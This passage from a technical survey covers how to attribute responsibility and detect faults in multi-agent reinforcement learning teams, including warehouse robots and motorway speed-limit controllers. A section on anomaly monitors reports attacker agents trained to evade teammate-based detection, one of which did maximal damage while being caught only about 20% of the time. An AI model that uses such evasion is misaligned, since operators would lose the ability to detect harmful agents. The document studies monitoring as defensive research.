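Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the definitions on a team version of the card game Goofspiel. In each round, players bid cards for a prize, and the team with the higher total wins it. Two agents that followed simple hand-written rules played against two opponents whose play was partly random. The researchers took 250 games that the agents lost or drew, with four to eight cards per player, and analysed them by searching through alternative actions.

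One five-card game ended 0–0 because every player always bid a card equal to the prize. Even for this simple game, the search found 19 combinations of causes, changed actions and contingencies. Agent 0 could have won the game for the team by changing only its first card. Agent 1 could also have won it by changing its first card, but only if someone's later play had changed too. Chockler and Halpern's method gives agent 0 a responsibility of 1 and agent 1 a responsibility of 1/2. The 2022 formula, with equal weights for all 19 combinations, reverses the ranking, giving agent 0 about 0.32 and agent 1 about 0.61.

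The researchers also counted how often the older definitions broke the two requirements that agents have the same information in the replay and that no smaller set of changes is enough. In games with 12 agent actions, the Halpern–Pearl definition misclassified at least two actions as causes in half of the games, and the but-for test misclassified at least three. Correcting these errors changed the agents' combined responsibility by at most 50% to 112% in any game, depending on the method, and typically by less. The new definition meets both requirements by design, so these counts can't show that it is right. Asking people to judge the same games would be a more independent test.

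The search would also be impractical for most trained teams. Four robots that each choose among five actions at every step make 2,000 decisions in a 500-step episode. Testing every change to one decision takes 8,000 replays, and testing every change to two takes about 32 million. The researchers acknowledge that harder tasks need faster algorithms.

### Responsibility for taking a risk

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) assigns responsibility for strategies whose results depend on chance. For each coalition, it calculates how low the other agents could bring the probability of the bad outcome if the coalition's members kept their strategies. It then uses the Shapley value to divide the avoidable part of the risk among the agents.

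In one example, two vehicles approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. Braking would have failed to stop the first vehicle with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6.

| Vehicles that keep their strategy of not braking | Lowest probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12 |
| First only | 0.6 |
| Second only | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

The first vehicle's responsibility is ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and the second's is 0.24. The first gets more because it had the better chance of stopping. If both had braked and crashed anyway, each would have a responsibility of 0. The scores describe strategies, so they would be the same for every crash that resulted from the same strategies.

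Mu and Najib support the method with proofs and this example, but no experiments. Efficiency, symmetry and the null-player property follow from the Shapley value. An agent's responsibility can fall when we define the outcome more broadly, even if the broader outcome is avoidable, although Mu and Najib claim that it can't. Suppose robot 1 can only drop a parcel or deliver it late, and robot 2 could prevent both by taking over but doesn't. If robot 1 drops the parcel, each robot has a responsibility of 1/2 for the drop. For the broader outcome "dropped or late", robot 1 has 0 and robot 2 has 1, because only robot 2 could have prevented it. The scores are sensible, but they depend on how we describe the failure, so an evaluator should choose the description before calculating them.

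### Learning the causal model from logs

All these methods need a model of the task. MACIE, Weinberg's method, tries to learn one from recorded episodes. An algorithm estimates which variables affect which others, and regression models estimate how. MACIE then replaces one agent's actions throughout the episode with those of a baseline policy, such as acting at random, and uses the learned model to predict how the other agents and the outcome would change. The agent's score is the actual outcome minus the average predicted outcome over 10 to 100 such replacements. MACIE also marks the steps where the predictions differ most from the recording and writes short explanations of the results.

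The published procedure doesn't infer the chance events of the recorded episode, so its score is closer to an average effect than to a true replay. Weinberg describes it as an average treatment effect. Like a local Shapley value, the score can't isolate one bad move, although the marked steps may help narrow it down.

Weinberg tested MACIE on 90 episodes from four scenarios. Its scores had an average magnitude of 5.07, with a standard deviation below 0.05, and it took 0.79 seconds per dataset on an ordinary processor. So MACIE is fast and consistent, but a wrong causal model can also give consistent answers. A better test would compare MACIE's predictions with replays in the original simulator.

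### Two models that fit the same data

Even a model that fits the data perfectly may give the wrong answer about one episode. Suppose a falling shelf blocks a robot on 1% of trips through aisle 1 and 10% of trips through aisle 2. The robot takes aisle 1, and a shelf blocks it. The two rates don't determine whether a shelf would also have blocked it in aisle 2 on that trip.

If the shelves in the two aisles fall independently, there is a 90% chance that aisle 2 would have been clear. Triantafyllou and colleagues instead use Gumbel-Max models in their experiments. In these models, a replay can switch to a new outcome only if the changed action makes that outcome more likely relative to the recorded one. Switching to aisle 2 makes a blockage more likely, so a Gumbel-Max model implies that the robot would certainly have been blocked there too.

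Both models predict blockages on 1% and 10% of trips, so trip records can't show which is right. Someone could check whether a shelf had fallen in aisle 2, but few failures leave such clear evidence. The researchers acknowledge that the choice of model can strongly affect claims about causes. They chose Gumbel-Max because it rules out one kind of counterintuitive answer. Their definitions also assume that we know the causal model, the chance events and the agents' policies. The researchers call removing the last two assumptions critical for practical use.

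### Causing a failure without foreseeing it

If aisle 2 was clear, the robot's choice of aisle 1 caused the delay, and its responsibility is 1. This may seem unfair, because the robot chose the safer aisle and could not have known about the shelf. Triantafyllou and colleagues answer this kind of objection with Chockler and Halpern's distinction between blame, which depends on what an agent believed, and responsibility, which does not. Triantafyllou and colleagues' 2022 methods measure only responsibility.

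The 2021 paper by Triantafyllou and colleagues uses the word "blame" but judges agents only by results. In its example, two drivers collide at a junction. One ran a stop sign and after that could not have avoided the crash, while the other could probably have avoided it by speeding. Judged only by results, the second driver deserves more blame, although the first broke the law. Triantafyllou and colleagues respond that judging by results gives clear practical guidance when we can estimate what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, and that it should complement judgement by rules, not replace it.

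An evaluator can tell a trained robot's bad decision from bad luck by running a second test after the replay. The replay keeps the original chance events and shows whether the decision caused the failure. The second test starts from situations that would have looked the same to the robot and tries each action many times with new chance events. In the aisle example, this test would show that aisle 1 is ten times safer, so retraining the robot to avoid it would cause more delays.

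## What these checks can establish about a deployed team

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from simulators. When a team moves to a real warehouse, its policies usually stay the same, so a robot that receives the same observations will choose its actions the same way. But conditions at the real site affect how often it receives those observations and what happens after it acts. A finding about what a robot does in a given situation therefore carries over better than a finding about what it contributes to the team. If robot C adds five deliveries an episode in a simulator where wheels never slip, that figure is only a prediction about the real warehouse.

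### What an operator can still measure

Many checks also need things an operator may not have. The last column is a rough judgement for an operator who bought a trained team from another company and runs it on a physical site.

| Check | What it needs | Available after deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of behaviour | Logs of positions and actions | Yes, if the system keeps them |
| Shapley values | A simulator, a stand-in for each agent, thousands of episodes | Only with an accurate simulator |
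| Agent Importance | A simulator that software can copy at every step, a no-op, the reward | Only with an accurate simulator |
| Intended Cooperation Values | Recorded full states, policies that give action probabilities | Only if the supplier shares the policies |
| Gaps between Q-values | Each agent's own estimate of the team's return | Rarely |
| Cross-play | Partners from other training runs | Rarely, though older versions may do |
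| Fault tests | Permission to disturb an agent | In a simulator or a limited trial |
| Tracing the first failure | Policy gradients, fault-free episodes, a critic | Rarely, though someone could fit a critic to recordings |
| Causal replay | A causal model, the policies, the episode's chance events | Rarely |
| Monitoring teammates' actions | Fault-free recordings, a view of what each agent does | Usually |

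An operator without a simulator can remove a real robot from the team and count deliveries, but this is slow. Suppose daily deliveries vary with a standard deviation of 10. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a robot adds five deliveries a day, at the usual 5% significance level, the operator needs about 63 days with the robot and 63 without it. The operator should choose these days at random rather than use days when the robot is away for repair, because repairs may follow unusually busy periods.

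### Warehouse robots and speed limits

Krnjaic, Steleac and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers*, worked with Dematic, which builds warehouse systems. They trained a manager agent to send vehicles and pickers to different zones, and worker agents to choose where to go within those zones. In the largest standard warehouse, with 16 vehicles and eight pickers, their best method completed 1,371 order lines (requests for one type of item) per hour, compared with 1,230 for the better of two industry rules of thumb.

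All these results come from two simulators. Some layouts were based on Dematic customers' warehouses, but Krnjaic and colleagues don't report a trial in a real warehouse. They also report only the pick rate of the whole warehouse, although each agent earned its own rewards, such as 0.1 points for a picker that loaded an item. In one simulator, agents that shared a network did worse than other MARL teams. The researchers attribute this to frequent collisions and deadlocks. Counting how often each robot got stuck would be a simple way to check that explanation.

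*Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes 67 MARL controllers that went live on Interstate 24, a motorway near Nashville, in March 2024. Each sets the speed limit on one overhead gantry every 30 seconds, from 30 to 70 mph. They all use the same policy, which the researchers trained with eight controllers on a simulated seven-mile stretch. Each controller learned from its own reward, so this isn't strictly a shared-reward team.

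Before launch, the researchers ran the policy on live traffic data without posting the speed limits it chose. An operator could test a single retrained robot the same way. Such a test shows, without risk, what an agent would choose on real observations, but not what would happen if those choices were carried out. An earlier paper on the system, *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024), also measured the mismatch between simulated and real data and reports that the policy was robust to it.

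Fixed safety rules can override the policy. Over six months and 34 million decisions, the policy's choice took effect 81.3% of the time on the westbound side. Excluding gantries with a legal maximum below 70 mph raises this to 98.4%. Six of the 34 gantries have such limits, and the published figures imply that the policy's choice took effect only about 1.5% of the time there. The 81.3% average therefore describes neither those six controllers nor the other 28. The cause is harmless, since the shared policy selects 70 mph in light traffic and a rule lowers it to the legal limit.

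Zhang and colleagues plot every westbound gantry for one morning, but their scores cover the whole road or a long stretch of it. Neither they nor Krnjaic and colleagues score each agent separately. Other MARL teams may be in use, such as in traffic signals or vehicle fleets, and their operators may evaluate them differently.

The motorway study also shows why evaluators need independent measurements. The system seemed to warn drivers of slow traffic 98.0% of the time when measured with the radar data that also feeds the controllers, but only 88.6% of the time with more detailed camera data. Part of the gap may come from the approximate method used for the radar figure. The older rule-based system scored 74.4% on the camera data, but it was running in the background on traffic that the MARL team's limits had already influenced.

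The crash figures are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues report a 26% reduction, which appears to add a 14% fall while the system was lowering speed limits to a 12% rise at other times. Total crashes hardly changed, from 42.0 to 42.3 per month, while traffic grew by 6.6%. Secondary crashes, which can happen when drivers meet the queue behind an earlier crash, halved from 7.2 to 3.6 per month. The MARL team controlled the gantries for only about three and a half of the 12 months after the change, and the rule-based system controlled them for the rest, so these figures are weak evidence of the team's effect and can't be used to evaluate any one controller.

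### Monitoring agents while they work

An operator can also have agents watch each other. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023), in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network for each pair of agents after the team itself has finished training. The network uses one agent's observations to predict the other's next action. At each step, the observer compares the probability p of the action its teammate took with that of the most likely action, and averages the result over the last w steps:

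$$c_t=\frac{1}{w}\sum_{l=t-w+1}^{t}\log\frac{p_l(a_l)}{\max_a p_l(a)}$$

Suppose a robot is predicted to drive forward with probability 0.7, turn with probability 0.2 and stop with probability 0.1. Driving forward scores 0 and stopping scores −1.95. If the prediction stays the same while the robot drives forward once and stops twice, its average score is −1.30. The observer raises an alarm when the average falls below a set threshold.

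Kazari and colleagues tested this by taking over one agent in each team or feeding it false observations. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen attacked episode looks more abnormal than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Task | Most harmful actions | False observations |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 5 units | 1 | 0.999 |
| StarCraft, 10 units | 1 | 0.999 |
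| Predator–prey, 3 predators | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| Foraging, 5 agents | 0.979 | 0.873 |

In the battle with ten units, where episodes last up to 150 steps, detection took fewer than ten steps on average, with almost no false alarms.

The researchers also trained attackers to avoid detection, which in most tasks meant doing less damage. In foraging, however, one of these attackers did as much damage as the worst attack and was detected only about 20% of the time. The researchers suggest that the agents may see too little of each other, or that the task requires such exact cooperation that a small change ruins it. Ordinary faults could cause the same problem. For example, a robot that always arrives one step late for a joint load may look almost normal.

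Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to continuous actions, such as motor speeds. The observer now predicts a bell-shaped distribution over d action dimensions. If the prediction is right, the score z at each step has a mean m of −d/2 and a variance σ² of d/2. This allows the observer to keep a running total of unusually low scores:

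$$C_t=\max\Big(0,\;C_{t-1}+\frac{m-z_t}{\sigma}-w\Big)$$

The small allowance w stops ordinary variation from adding up. With four dimensions, m is −2 and σ is 1.41. If the score drops to −5 and w is 0.5, the total grows by 1.62 per step and passes an alarm threshold of 10 at the seventh step. A second total tracks unusually high scores.

The AUC was at least 0.993 for the most damaging attack in all four tasks. Random actions were sometimes much harder to detect, with an AUC of 0.677 in a predator–prey game with messages. The team's reward in that case fell from 37.6 to 30.4, two thirds of the drop under the worst attack, though Kazari and colleagues call the damage negligible. The poor detection of random actions is worrying for operators, because a broken robot is more likely to act erratically than to carry out the most harmful plan. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025),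 which also compares robots' actions with predictions, gives some support to the idea that harmful agents are easier to detect. Excluding robots that failed in their aim raised the detection rate for one type of hostile robot from 88.3% to 96.1%.

Even a perfect monitor of this kind detects only departures from trained behaviour. A robot that was already idle during training looks normal, while a retrained robot that works better may set off an alarm. False alarms are also a problem when faults are rare. Suppose a monitor catches every fault, faults occur in one episode out of 1,000, and 1% of normal episodes set off an alarm. In 10,000 episodes, there will be about 10 real alarms and 100 false ones.

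Comparing agents with each other could reveal some that were unusual from the start. *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) summarises how each simulated traffic signal moves between situations and actions, adds statistics about its communication, and looks for signals that differ from the rest. For signals stuck on one setting, the average AUC was 0.905 in a network of 100 signals but 0.592 in a network of 25. For signals that received inverted queue data, it was only 0.571 in the network of 100. The detector was also given the share of signals that were faulty, which an operator wouldn't know.

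Ranking the signals by reward gave an AUC of exactly 0.500 in every condition, most likely because all the signals had the same recorded reward and the ranking therefore could not separate the faulty ones from the others.

### Explaining agents to the people in charge

People also have to understand what the agents are doing. In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) generate written answers to questions such as "When does a drone rescue a victim?" Their method sorts recorded situations by whether the rescue happened and finds a short logical condition that separates the two groups. It also filters out robots and facts irrelevant to the task.

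In a study, 116 people used these explanations to predict what simulated rescue robots would do. They answered an average of 5.2 of 6 questions correctly, compared with 2.3 when they used unfiltered explanations, which did not always show which robots had to work together. Participants also answered two questions such as which robots were needed to remove an obstacle. They got an average of 1.8 right with a chart of the robots' tasks and 0.9 with an animation.

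No participants answered the questions without being given an explanation, so the study doesn't directly measure what explanations add. But if all the prediction questions had the same format as the published examples, guessing would give about 2.4 correct answers out of 6. The unfiltered explanations may therefore have helped no more than having no explanation.

Two later studies used similar designs. In *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (2023), 88 people read an explanation of why a team could not carry out one plan and then judged whether it could carry out another. The method rejects a plan when it finds no way to complete it in the behaviour it sampled, so the team may still be able to carry out a rejected plan.

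*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) separates conditions that must hold for a task to happen from those that may matter. With its summaries, 20 people answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions correctly, compared with 3.1 using a separate chart for each agent. In another test, 21 people also did better with its written explanations. These people studied a rescue scenario with four robots and four tasks. For four warehouse robots with 19 tasks, the explanation of when a task happens listed 153 conditions that may matter and none that must hold, which would be of little use to an operator.

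The questions in the 2022 and 2025 studies were mostly about which robots do which tasks, and when. Good answers don't show that an operator could use the explanations to find an idle or faulty robot.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a team completes n independent episodes without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

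$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 1,000 episodes, the limit is 0.3%. A single failure in those episodes would raise it to about 0.47%.

The limit applies only to the conditions that the episodes sampled, so a thousand episodes on dry floors don't limit the failure rate on wet ones. The limit also applies only to the team that was tested, and updating the policy can make earlier evidence less relevant. The software behind the motorway system had gone through 16 releases by December 2024.

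Independence matters just as much. The 34 million decisions on the motorway are far from independent, because neighbouring controllers respond to the same traffic jam and each makes a new decision every 30 seconds. If we treat each weekday morning as one episode, six months contain about 130 episodes. Even if none had gone wrong, the limit would be 2.3%.

The limits are weaker for individual agents. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 episodes with a team of ten robots, breaks one robot in each episode, and sees no failures. With only 100 episodes per robot, the limit on the team's failure rate when a particular robot breaks is 3%. To be 95% confident about all ten limits at once, the evaluator has to raise each one to about 5.2%. Limiting the rate to 0.3% for each robot separately would take 10,000 episodes without a failure.

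### Assurance frameworks for swarms

Safety assurance means building a documented case that a system is safe enough to use. *AERoS* (2023) sets out a six-stage process for robot swarms: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, modelling the swarm's behaviour, verifying the model and deploying it. It focuses on emergent behaviour, which arises when robots interact with each other and their surroundings. It argues that existing standards cover individual robots but not the safety of the swarm.

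This division could leave untested whether one robot's learned policy can take over when its partner fails. A standard for individual robots may check that a robot stops before hitting someone, while a process for swarms may check that the whole group completes its work safely. Taking over for a partner is an individual robot's ability, but testing that robot alone can't measure it, so an evaluator would have to add it explicitly to the swarm's safety requirements.

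Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, check a swarm in a public cloakroom using formal models, two levels of simulation and real robots. The formal models use data from the simulations to describe the swarm as a whole. Agreement between the methods gives more confidence than any one of them alone. The same approach could work for individual agents. An evaluator could stop each robot in turn in both a simple and a detailed simulator, then repeat the most worrying cases at the real site.
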